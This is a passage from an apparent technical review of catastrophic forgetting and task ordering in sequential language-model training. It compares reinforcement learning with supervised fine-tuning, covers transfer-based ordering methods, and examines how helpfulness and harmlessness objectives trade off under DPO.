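where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. This is the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one. It is large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the starting model often gave. A developer can track it without any data from earlier tasks.

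Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A and B are both correct. If reinforcement learning cuts C to 5% and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, A rises to about 59% and B to about 36%, and $D$ is 0.14. Supervised training on demonstrations that always use B might instead give 5% for A, 90% for B and 5% for C. That model is also right 95% of the time, but its $D$ is 1.10, almost eight times as large.

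In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For language models, the fit with $D$ was weaker, at 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the set of correct labels that minimized $D$. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result, that imitating a Qwen teacher caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

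A theorem shows that, with a right-or-wrong reward and some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. Closeness here means divergence in the opposite direction from $D$, but in the image experiment that divergence predicted forgetting almost as well as $D$ did, at 93%.

Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship in their own runs, with a correlation of 0.52. Supervised training on Countdown moved their smallest Llama model about twenty times as far as training on instruction following, but caused slightly less forgetting (24.2 points against 26.2). The measure seems more useful for comparing methods on one task than for comparing tasks. This seriously limits its use in planning a curriculum, because choosing an order means comparing tasks.

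In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a case where reinforcement learning kept more old ability despite a larger divergence. Their result does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the old tasks' prompts and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

### How much of the gap is the learning rate

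Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, showed that training settings caused most of the supervised forgetting in these comparisons. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with learning rates five to ten times lower and smaller batches. Each cell below gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points:

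| Llama model and training task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, but the model then failed to learn the task well. Smaller batches may explain the different result, since they give the model more updates from the same data.

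Reinforcement learning keeps some advantage, retaining about three points more on the 1B model. On one task, bar-exam questions, Joshi and colleagues found that even the retuned supervised model lost 9.9 points, while an on-policy variant of supervised training lost 5.4. They found that on-policy training tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although high rates could still cause severe forgetting. They did not test DPO or reward-model training.

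They also trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. At the original settings, the second stage caused catastrophic forgetting of the science. Lowering the learning rate and batch size in the second stage alone preserved the model's science performance without changing the order. Researchers should therefore compare a curriculum with a well-tuned baseline. If both use a learning rate that causes heavy forgetting, the curriculum may look useful for reducing forgetting that a lower rate would have prevented.

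### When on-policy training was not enough

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained robot-control models on one task after another, with GRPO and an automatic check of whether the robot succeeded. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and turned camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small correction, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

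| Training | Final average success (%) | Average loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, large model, LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised instead of GRPO | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| 12-million-parameter model | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| Without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The small model's loss looks modest only because it had learned so little. To explain why size helps, Hu and colleagues calculated

$$E_F = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}$$

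where $g_d$ is the new task's gradient for weight $d$ and $f_d$ estimates how sensitive pretrained abilities are to that weight. A high value means that the new task pushes on weights that older abilities depend on. The average was 0.16 for the small model and 0.02 for the large one, which has many more directions in which it can change harmlessly.

The evidence that LoRA is necessary is weaker. Full fine-tuning ended far below the model's starting success rate of 57%, so the damage was not limited to the earlier tasks. It also changed the weights about ten times as much as LoRA did. A learning rate that suits LoRA can be much too high for full fine-tuning, so the poor result may also be due to tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting from reinforcement learning even though their updates had full rank.

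### Whether order can be ignored

On-policy reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong checks may forget so little that task order hardly matters. Hu and colleagues reshuffled their tasks three times and got final success rates of 79.8%, 81.2% and 80.2%, against 81.2% for the original order, with standard errors of up to one point. A sequence of 30 tasks also caused little forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites similar findings by Lai and colleagues for sequences of image-and-text tasks. But Hu and colleagues' tasks all involved moving objects with a robot arm, and none rewarded undoing what another had taught.

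The conclusion is much less certain for preference training. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it lacks the on-policy data that seems to provide most of the protection against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a similar method with no reference model, on correct and incorrect science answers that the model had not generated. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. DPO's reference model might reduce forgetting, and so might pairs sampled from the current model, though those pairs become outdated as training continues. The ten-point fall in helpfulness accuracy that Bhandari and colleagues measured occurred with DPO.

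The theorem about the closest correct policy relies on many answers being equally good, but a learned reward model can score such answers differently. In the example above, a right-or-wrong check gives A and B the same reward, so training leaves their proportions unchanged. A reward model might score A at 2.1 and B at 2.2. The policy with the highest expected reward then always answers B, and without a penalty, enough training will take the model at least as far from its start as imitation did. On an unfamiliar prompt, that gap of 0.1 may be only error in the reward model. Lin and colleagues' finding that the tax grew with the reward fits this account but does not prove it.

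Finally, most of the language-model experiments measured a single training stage, while developers run many, often including supervised ones. If each of eight stages removed 2% of what remained of a skill, a loss that is easy to miss, the model would lose about 15% of it in total. Small losses may not add up this way, since later training sometimes restores an earlier skill. The stage-by-stage scores in *Nemotron-Cascade* can be used to check whether they do in a real pipeline.

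## Choosing a task order from measured backward transfer

If each effect in a transfer table stays the same wherever it occurs in a sequence, a developer can add up the effects to predict the result of every possible order, then train a model only in the order predicted to be best. Li and colleagues built their Omni-Thinker method on this idea. Comparisons with trained models suggest that such predictions are accurate enough to avoid the worst orders but not to rank the best few.

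### From a transfer table to an order

The method starts with the log version of the transfer table, built from one training run per task. Li and colleagues used GRPO for all four tasks. For writing, the AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Two assumptions turn this table into predictions. One is that transfer is constant, so training on task $i$ changes the log score on task $j$ by $B_{i,j}$ at any point in the sequence. The other is that every task saturates, meaning that its own training stage always brings it to the same score, whatever the model trained on before. Only later stages can then move a task away from that score:

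$$\log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{end}) = \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{start}) + B_{j,j} + \sum_{i \text{ after } j} B_{i,j}$$

The predicted average improvement over all $K$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_j B_{j,j} + \sum_{j \text{ before } i} B_{i,j}\Big)$$

The first sum is the same for every order, so the developer only needs to maximize the second. Each pair of tasks adds one number to it, which is the effect of the later task on the earlier one. If maths comes before coding, for example, that number is the effect of coding on maths.

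Mathematicians call this the linear ordering problem: rearrange the rows and columns of a table, using the same order for both, so that the entries on one side of the diagonal have the largest possible sum. The problem is easy when the pairwise preferences are consistent, but they can form a cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, and then every order violates at least one of them. Finding the order whose violations lose the least is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large table.

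Searching for the best order is usually easy. A computer can compute the totals for all 24 orders of four tasks instantly. Twenty tasks have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, but a program that stores the best order for each subset of tasks has to consider only about a million subsets. The twenty separate training runs needed to fill in the table take far more compute.

### The four tasks, pair by pair

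The starting model of Li and colleagues scored 55.5% on maths, 29.6% on coding, 41.5% on general questions and 74.2% on writing. Training on general questions lowered the writing score to 63.0%, a log change of $\log(63.0/74.2) = -0.164$. Training on writing raised the general questions score to 42.0%, a log change of +0.012. General questions should therefore come before writing. The same comparison for all six pairs gives:

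| Pair | Effect on the first task if it comes first | Effect on the second task if it comes first | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, maths | +0.010 | −0.007 | Coding |
| Coding, general questions | +0.030 | −0.034 | Coding |
| Coding, writing | +0.017 | −0.036 | Coding |
| Maths, general questions | −0.007 | −0.091 | Maths |
| Maths, writing | +0.009 | 0.000 | Maths |
| General questions, writing | +0.012 | −0.164 | General questions |

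There is no cycle, so the best order is coding, maths, general questions, then writing. The effects in this order add up to about +0.07, and those in the reverse order to about −0.33. Dividing the difference of 0.40 by four tasks gives 0.10, so the geometric mean of the four final scores should be about 10.6% higher with the best order than with its reverse.

General questions and writing account for 44% of that difference. The writing score is also the least reliable, because it comes from only twenty test questions. The choice between coding and maths contributes only 4%, and noise could easily reverse it.

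The table is easy to read in the wrong direction. The first version of the paper labels the rows as the tasks trained, but explains a cell as the effect of its column on its row. Swapping rows and columns makes the method return the reverse of the best order.

Li and colleagues also use a shortcut that avoids the search. They average the transfer each task receives from the others, then train from the least forgettable task to the most. In log units, the averages are +0.019 for coding, −0.002 for maths, −0.038 for general questions and −0.066 for writing. This gives the same order as the full comparison.

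The shortcut can fail because it ranks tasks by how much their own scores drop, not by how much they lower other tasks' scores. Suppose training on B or C lowers the other's score by 0.10 and A's by 0.025, while training on A lowers neither. A has the smallest total drop, so the shortcut trains it first, and the drops add up to 0.15. Training A last reduces the total to 0.10, because no later training lowers A's score. With few tasks there is no reason to accept this risk, since checking every order takes no extra training.

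### Predicted and measured scores

Li and colleagues trained the model on coding first, then maths, general questions, and writing. The measured scores below come from the first version of their paper, and the predictions come from the appendix of a later version. The two versions report slightly different scores for the starting model (55.9% and 55.5% on maths), so gaps of half a point mean little.

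| Task | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 57.3 | 59.6 |
| Coding | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| General questions | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| Creative writing | 78.4 | 84.2 |

The predictions for coding and general questions are very close to the measured scores. The writing score was almost six points higher than predicted, but on twenty questions that is only about one answer. If the difference is real, the earlier stages helped the model learn to write, which contradicts the saturation assumption.

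The planned order's average score was 5.2% higher than with joint training and 9.1% higher than with merging, which combines the weights of the four single-task models. Joint training came close to the planned order on writing, at 83.0%, but scored only 48.8% on general questions. The reverse order did worse than the planned one, especially on the open-ended tasks, and scored 58.2% on maths.

Li and colleagues attribute departures from the predictions to changes in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. Each training stage passes on its entropy as well as its accuracy to the next, but the formula includes only accuracy. Entropy matters because GRPO learns by comparing answers, and it has little to compare when the model gives nearly the same answer sixteen times. Li and colleagues also rejected the order favoured by transfers from validation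 questions (coding, writing, maths, general questions), citing the effect of its early writing stage on entropy.

For the test questions, the top-ranked order in the appendix puts maths before coding, contrary to the table above. Its predicted advantage is about 0.6%. The appendix's figures imply that maths training lowers the coding score by about 6%, whereas the averages used above show a rise of 1%. These estimates are too unstable to settle whether maths or coding should come first.

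The test and validation results differ more on the order of general questions and writing. On test questions, moving general questions after writing lowers the predicted writing score from 78.4% to 66.6%. On validation questions, the same change raises it from 32.6% to 32.8%, so the strongest reason for training on writing last does not hold there. The predicted gap between the best and worst orders is also much smaller with the validation transfers, at about 5% instead of 15%.

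The order that Li and colleagues trained ranks second on both lists, which is stronger support for it than ranking first on only one. A developer can calculate the ranking from two separate sets of questions and choose an order near the top of both. The evidence for the method is still limited, because it comes from one model and only a few of the 24 orders, and the predictions in the table use transfers measured on the test questions. The KL penalty was also set to zero, and transfers may be smaller when a penalty limits how far each stage can move the model.

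### Every order of three tasks

Training a model on the tasks in every order is the most direct way to test the two assumptions. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for two sets of three tasks. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 problems per task and checked the answers automatically. The tasks were maths, multiple-choice science questions, puzzles, and logic problems in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth.

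The first experiments used pairs of tasks. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on science, and further training on maths cut that to 25.4%. Training on maths first and science second gave 40.8% on science and left maths at 83.3%, slightly above its score from maths training alone. Training on maths first was better for both tasks.

These results also show a problem with measuring transfer from the starting model. When Yang and colleagues trained the base model on maths alone, its science score rose by 9 points. When they trained it on science first, the same maths training lowered the science score by 12.9 points. A base model can gain from almost any training, perhaps because it learns to reason at length and to answer in the expected form. Once it has learned this, the gain is gone and only the interference remains. The problem may be smaller for Li and colleagues, whose model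 already followed instructions before they took any measurements.

Measuring transfer after a first training stage avoids this problem, and Yang and colleagues report these measurements for every pair of tasks. Putting them into Omni-Thinker's formula, in percentage points, gives a predicted average score for each order of maths, science and logic. The predictions in the second column of the table below use the saturation assumption. Those in the third column drop it and add the effect of earlier tasks on how well the model learns later ones.

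| Order | Predicted, later effects only (%) | Predicted, earlier effects added (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, maths, science | 67.5 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Maths, logic, science | 68.0 | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| Maths, science, logic | 69.4 | 67.6 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, maths | 63.0 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, maths | 64.5 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Science, maths, logic | 65.0 | 60.7 | 56.3 |

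The saturation-based predictions are right about the most important choice, which is to train maths before science. Every order with maths before science beats every order with science before maths, both in the predictions and in the trained models. Within each group of three orders, however, the predicted ranking is the reverse of the actual one. A developer who followed the predictions would have trained maths, science, then logic, and scored more than four points below the best order.

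The failure comes from the logic task. Training on science first lowers the model's later logic score by 7.6 points, so logic does not saturate at a fixed level. With such effects added, the predicted ranking matches the measured one except for two swapped neighbouring pairs. The worst order still scored four points below its prediction. Its logic score was 63.8%, far below what any pair of tasks would suggest, so three stages can interact in ways that do not show up in pairwise results.

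When puzzles replace logic, the simple formula is much more accurate. It correctly predicts that the best order is puzzles, maths, science, and all six predicted averages are within 1.2 points of the measured ones. Earlier training affects puzzles less than it affects logic, so assuming saturation causes less error.

Training on a mixture of all three tasks gave the highest average in both sets, 71.9% in the set with logic and 47.7% in the set with puzzles. The best orders reached 70.0% and 47.0%. Maths, however, scored highest when the tasks were trained in sequence. Yang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

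### Six negotiation tasks

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tested a transfer-based order on a longer sequence of tasks. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to negotiate for a user. The tasks include dividing a set of items between two sides (Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo), haggling over a price (Craigslist and Marketplace), negotiating a contract with five terms (Job Interview), and scheduling a meeting (Calendar). A program calculates a reward from 0 to 1 based on the final deal, so no person or AI judge rates the conversation.

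The researchers at Microsoft first trained one specialist model per task and tested each on all six. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward. The changes from the untrained model were:

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Calendar | CaSiNo | Deal-or-No-Deal | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
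| Calendar | +0.239 | −0.002 | +0.024 | −0.151 | −0.002 | −0.168 |
| CaSiNo | +0.030 | +0.027 | +0.014 | −0.009 | −0.006 | −0.016 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +0.069 | +0.015 | +0.073 | −0.036 | −0.024 | +0.002 |
| Craigslist | −0.035 | +0.018 | −0.019 | +0.265 | +0.317 | −0.032 |
| Marketplace | −0.033 | −0.012 | −0.025 | +0.184 | +0.664 | −0.108 |
| Job Interview | +0.072 | +0.035 | +0.027 | +0.010 | −0.013 | +0.115 |

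Hua and colleagues chose an order by reasoning from this table, without a formula. They put Calendar first because training on it hurts performance on other tasks the most. They put the two price tasks next to each other, with Craigslist first because it helps Marketplace more than Marketplace helps it. Job Interview went last because training on other tasks tends to reduce performance on it.

They compared this sequence with one random order and one that deliberately broke their rules. All three runs started from the same model, which had already learned some Craigslist bargaining by imitation, and trained for up to 200 steps per stage. After each stage, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average score on the tasks included so far.

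| Order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Transfer-aware: Calendar, CaSiNo, Deal-or-No-Deal, Craigslist, Marketplace, Job Interview | 0.627 |
| Random: Craigslist, Job Interview, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar, Marketplace | 0.584 |
| Anti-transfer: Job Interview, Marketplace, Craigslist, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar | 0.562 |

(One table in the paper prints 0.578 for the random order, but the scores in that table average 0.585.)

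The planned order did slightly better than the six separate specialists, which averaged 0.619 on their own tasks. Its advantage over the random order comes mostly from Calendar, where it scored 0.742 and the random order scored 0.541. Without Calendar, the planned order averages 0.604 and the random order 0.593, while the anti-transfer order is still clearly lower at 0.546. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a bad order hurts performance than that a planned order beats an arbitrary one. It also used only one random order, which is a weak control, and the reported error margins cover repeated tests of the finished models, not repeated training.

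Omni-Thinker's formula gives almost the same order for these tasks. When calculated from log changes, the order differs only in placing Marketplace before Craigslist. Hua and colleagues wanted Craigslist to prepare the model for Marketplace. The formula doesn't account for this preparation, because it is based on the assumption that Marketplace will saturate with or without it. Under the formula, training on Craigslist later should instead raise the Marketplace score further.

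That expectation cannot be met. Craigslist training raised the untrained model's Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, a factor of 2.8. The same factor applied after Marketplace training would raise the score from 0.838 to about 2.4, but the maximum is 1. Large positive transfers measured on a weak model usually reflect skills that the task's own training would also have taught. Before using the formula, a developer should cap predicted scores at a realistic maximum or count only the losses.

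The scores after each stage of the planned sequence also test whether transfer is constant. In fifteen cases, a later stage could change the score on a task that had already been trained. The table predicts the direction of change correctly in eight of them, hardly better than chance, but in six of the seven where it predicts a change of at least 0.03. The predicted sizes are less accurate. CaSiNo training raised the Calendar score by 0.112 instead of the predicted 0.030, and Job Interview training lowered it slightly instead of raising it by the predicted 0.072. These scores come from a small validation set, so some of the mismatch is noise. It still seems sensible to choose the order from the large entries and ignore the small ones.

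### Distances and gradients

Before researchers applied measured transfer to language models, they tried ordering tasks by how different they were from one another. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) trained image classifiers on labelled examples. They first showed that changing the task order affected forgetting much more than changing only the random seed. They then treated the differences between tasks as distances and looked for the shortest and longest paths that visited each task once.

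Their first measure of distance used the settings that had generated a set of artificial tasks. Since real tasks have no such settings, they also calculated a distance from the model itself:

$$c(j,k) = g_k^{\top} H_j\, g_k$$

$g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on the new task $k$, which points in the direction in weight space where that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H_j$ describes how the loss on the old task $j$ curves around the weights the model reached on that task. The distance is large when the old task's loss curves sharply along the direction in which training on the new task will push the weights.

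The longest route caused the least forgetting, although Bell and Lawrence had expected the shortest route to do so. With the curvature measure, average forgetting was 0.035 to 0.105 lower on the longest route than on the shortest in all four experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that large steps between consecutive tasks reduce the overlap between the features the network uses for each. The practical benefit was small. The longest route was significantly better than a random order in only one of the four experiments, and its advantage over the shortest route was smaller with ten tasks than with five.

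A route counts only the distances between neighbouring tasks, but every later task can affect the first one. Linear ordering includes all of these effects and uses measured changes in score, so it does not depend on a theory about whether similar tasks protect or overwrite each other. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) combines the two ideas for fine-tuning by scoring each candidate sequence on the conflict between neighbouring tasks, with separate terms for protecting the first task and for the safety of the last.

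Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, replaces full training runs with a calculation from gradients. Suppose a model takes one small step of size $\eta$ on task A and one on task B. The final weights depend on the order of the steps, and the difference is approximately

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

The difference arises because the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows. To choose an order, the method checks whether this difference in weights points towards higher or lower loss on a target task $E$:

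$$\sigma = g_E \cdot (H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

If $\sigma$ is negative, training on A and then B should give a lower loss on $E$ than the reverse order. The target $E$ can be an ability that the developer wants to protect.

In the two-weight model from the background section, with zero starting weights and a step size of 0.1, a step on task A followed by one on task B gives weights of (0.18, 0.20). The opposite order gives (0.20, 0.20). The first weight is 0.02 lower when task A comes first, exactly as the formula predicts. Task A needs the two weights to add up to 2, so it does slightly better when it comes second. Task B needs the first weight to be zero, so it also does better when it comes second.

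Sweeney tested the calculation with DPO on subsets of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged answers, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With one training step per subset, the calculation identified the better order for 98.9% of pairs. With 20 steps, accuracy fell to 72.2%. On ordinary text prediction with a Llama model, accuracy was 81.5% after 20 steps and 65.3% after 50, and a real training stage may have hundreds of steps.

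Another limitation is that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each step using running averages of earlier gradients. With AdamW, accuracy after 20 steps was only 57.1%. Sweeney also trained only part of the final layer in the main language-model experiments. The calculation could screen dozens of small datasets with little compute, but it does not yet provide a reliable order for a few long reinforcement learning stages. None of these experiments used human comparisons, so it is unclear how well any transfer-based order would work with them.

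### The cost of measuring and remeasuring

For $K$ tasks, the transfer table requires $K$ single-task runs and the final sequence requires $K$ more stages, so planning an order roughly doubles the training compute. Repeating each single-task run with three seeds brings the total to four times the compute of the sequence alone. Some of this work may be reusable, since a developer can also distil the single-task models into one model, as Hua and colleagues did in a separate experiment.

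Measuring transfer after a first training stage is more reliable but needs another $K(K-1)$ runs, which is 12 for four tasks and 56 for eight. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to build the table from single-task runs and then test only the pairs that matter most. In the four-task example, the pair worth measuring again would be general questions and writing. Coding and maths could go in whichever order is convenient, because the predicted difference is too small to matter.

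Shorter pilot runs use less compute, but they can get the sign of backward transfer wrong if a score rises early and falls later, as Lin and colleagues found with common-sense question answering. Pilots should use the same learning rate as the real stages and run long enough to show such reversals.

A developer needs to measure the table again after changing the base model, the reward or judge, a task's training data, the learning rate or the length of the stages. Adding a task requires only one new training run, with the resulting model tested on all the tasks, and a test of each existing single-task model on the new task.

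Transfer can also change during the sequence, as the reversal between maths and science showed. In a long sequence, the developer can run short pilots of the remaining tasks from the current checkpoint before choosing the next stage. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) re-estimates transfer from gradients throughout training and uses the estimates to decide how often to sample each task. With separate stages, new pilots are most useful after a stage whose measured effects differ clearly from those in the table, because the remaining predictions rely on the same assumptions.

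## Ordering helpfulness, harmlessness and other preference objectives

Most of the evidence on task order comes from tasks that a program can check. When models are trained on two preference objectives in sequence, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, results differ on which one they retain. In some experiments, models kept almost all of their harmlessness after later helpfulness training, but in another they lost most of their harmlessness gains. The outcome seems to depend largely on how strongly the data signal each preference and on whether researchers score stored answers or new ones.

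### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, in both orders, using four datasets. HH-RLHF contains separate sets of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, also with human labels, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. The researchers built pairs for verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, in which human raters scored answers on several attributes. They built pairs for instruction following and honesty from the AI-judged answers in UltraFeedback. They trained only LoRA adapters, equal to about 1% of the model's parameters.

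The table gives relative preference accuracy in percent, where 50% is the original model's score.

| Dataset and order | First objective, after its own stage | First objective, at the end | Second objective, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
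| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% when helpfulness came second, and the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% when harmlessness came second. Training on harmlessness first caused a much smaller loss in margin, but the final scores for the two orders were much closer. Harmlessness ended at 61.4% in one order and 59.7% in the other, and helpfulness at 57.8% and 55.4%.

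The losses are misleading because they don't account for how much the first stage lowers accuracy on the second objective. Harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, and helpfulness training alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. The second stage had to recover this lost accuracy before it could produce a net gain. Neither order brought either objective within five points of what a single stage had achieved.

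Training on harmlessness first gives higher scores on both objectives in both safety datasets, but only by 0.5 to 2.4 points. With 1,000 test pairs, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for a difference between scores near 60%. Bhandari and colleagues also used only one training seed, so the advantage could be due to chance.

The other datasets show that an objective survives later training better when its own stage leaves a large margin. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness did not fall when helpfulness was trained second, but helpfulness fell ten points when harmlessness was trained second. The average harmlessness margin after its own stage was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.9 on HH-RLHF. A later stage has to erase a pair's whole margin before that pair counts as lost.

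On UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty both improved in either order. Training on instruction following alone had already raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, so the second stage largely continued the first. Order hardly matters when two objectives overlap this much. The overlap may exist because the same AI judge rated the same answers on both attributes, and a good answer tends to get high marks for everything.

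### Which pairs lose

Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the first objective's pairs into quarters by their length-normalised margin after the first stage. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the lowest-margin quarter stayed the same and the highest-margin quarter lost 0.093, about twice the overall average. Only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved. When helpfulness came second, 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs improved, and the small losses were mainly among the pairs with the lowest margins.

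On PKU-SafeRLHF, every quarter of the harmlessness pairs improved during helpfulness training, with gains ranging from 0.032 in the lowest quarter to 0.151 in the highest. On UltraFeedback, the top quarters gained 0.805 and 1.027, several times as much as any other quarter.

Regression to the mean among extreme margins may explain part of the HH-RLHF loss, but not the gains, which run in the opposite direction. The HH-RLHF result means that a developer who tests retention only on borderline pairs would miss the largest losses.

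### Why the earlier objective declines

An obvious explanation is that the second objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the first. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by comparing two gradients at intervals during the second stage, one for the current objective and one for the earlier objective on a fixed batch:

$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{current}} \cdot g_{\text{previous}}}{\|g_{\text{current}}\|\,\|g_{\text{previous}}\|}$$

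A value of +1 means that both objectives would change the weights in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. The averages for the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The HH-RLHF data also contained no pairs with reversed labels, and under 1% of the prompts appeared in both sets. By this measure, later training did not directly oppose the earlier objective.

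Damage does not require direct opposition. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, start from a model that has reached a minimum of the first task's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. If a second task then moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the first task's loss changes by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

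$H$ is the Hessian of the first task's loss, and $\rho(H)$ is its largest eigenvalue, which measures the steepest curvature. The upper limit depends on how sharply the loss curves and how far the weights move, whatever the second task's objective. In the two-weight model from the background section, task A's gradient is zero when training on task B begins, yet B's updates still ruin performance on A. The formula fits DPO less well, because a single pass over the data probably doesn't reach a minimum.

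The near-zero cosines also may not rule out opposition, because gradients from small batches are noisy and noise pulls a cosine towards zero. If the part of each gradient that reflects its objective had a tenth of the gradient's length, and the rest were specific to the batch, two completely opposed objectives would give a cosine of −0.01. The cosine between two batches of the same objective would show how large a value to expect with this much noise.

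Bhandari and colleagues also report that the second stage moved the adapters in a direction orthogonal to their first-stage values. This is weak evidence, because most of the norm of the first-stage adapters probably comes from their random initial values. The norm was nearly the same in all eight runs, 48.8 to 49.4, although the stages ranged from about 60 to 875 steps.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, obtained a result that is hard to reconcile with gradients at right angles. They trained models on human-labelled safety pairs and removed from each update the part that lay along the gradients of general abilities:

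$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

The $u_j$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span those gradients. After safety training with DPO, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8% on an automatically checked instruction-following test with the subtraction and 41.2% without it. This suggests that safety gradients overlap with these vectors, since the subtraction would otherwise change almost nothing. But the subtraction also weakened the safety training, lowering the score on one test of harmful requests from 97.7% to 85.9%, so milder training may account for some of the difference in instruction following.

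Bhandari and colleagues suggest drift and unequal signal strength as explanations. In their account, the second stage changes the weights without any earlier preference pairs to limit the change, which erases a weak preference but not a strong one. This fits the contrast between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

### New answers instead of stored ones

Bhandari and colleagues scored stored answers and did not train a model on both objectives at once. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide both missing comparisons in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They trained a Llama-3 model with DPO on human-labelled harmlessness pairs from SafeRLHF and AI-judged helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. AI judges then graded the model's new answers for safety on harmful requests and for helpfulness on ordinary ones.

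| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| Both at once | 56.2 | 71.1 |

In this experiment, each objective scored higher when it was trained last. Training on helpfulness second lowered the harmlessness score by 34 points, most of what the first stage had added. Training on both at once gave almost the same result as training on helpfulness last, so it did not avoid the trade-off.

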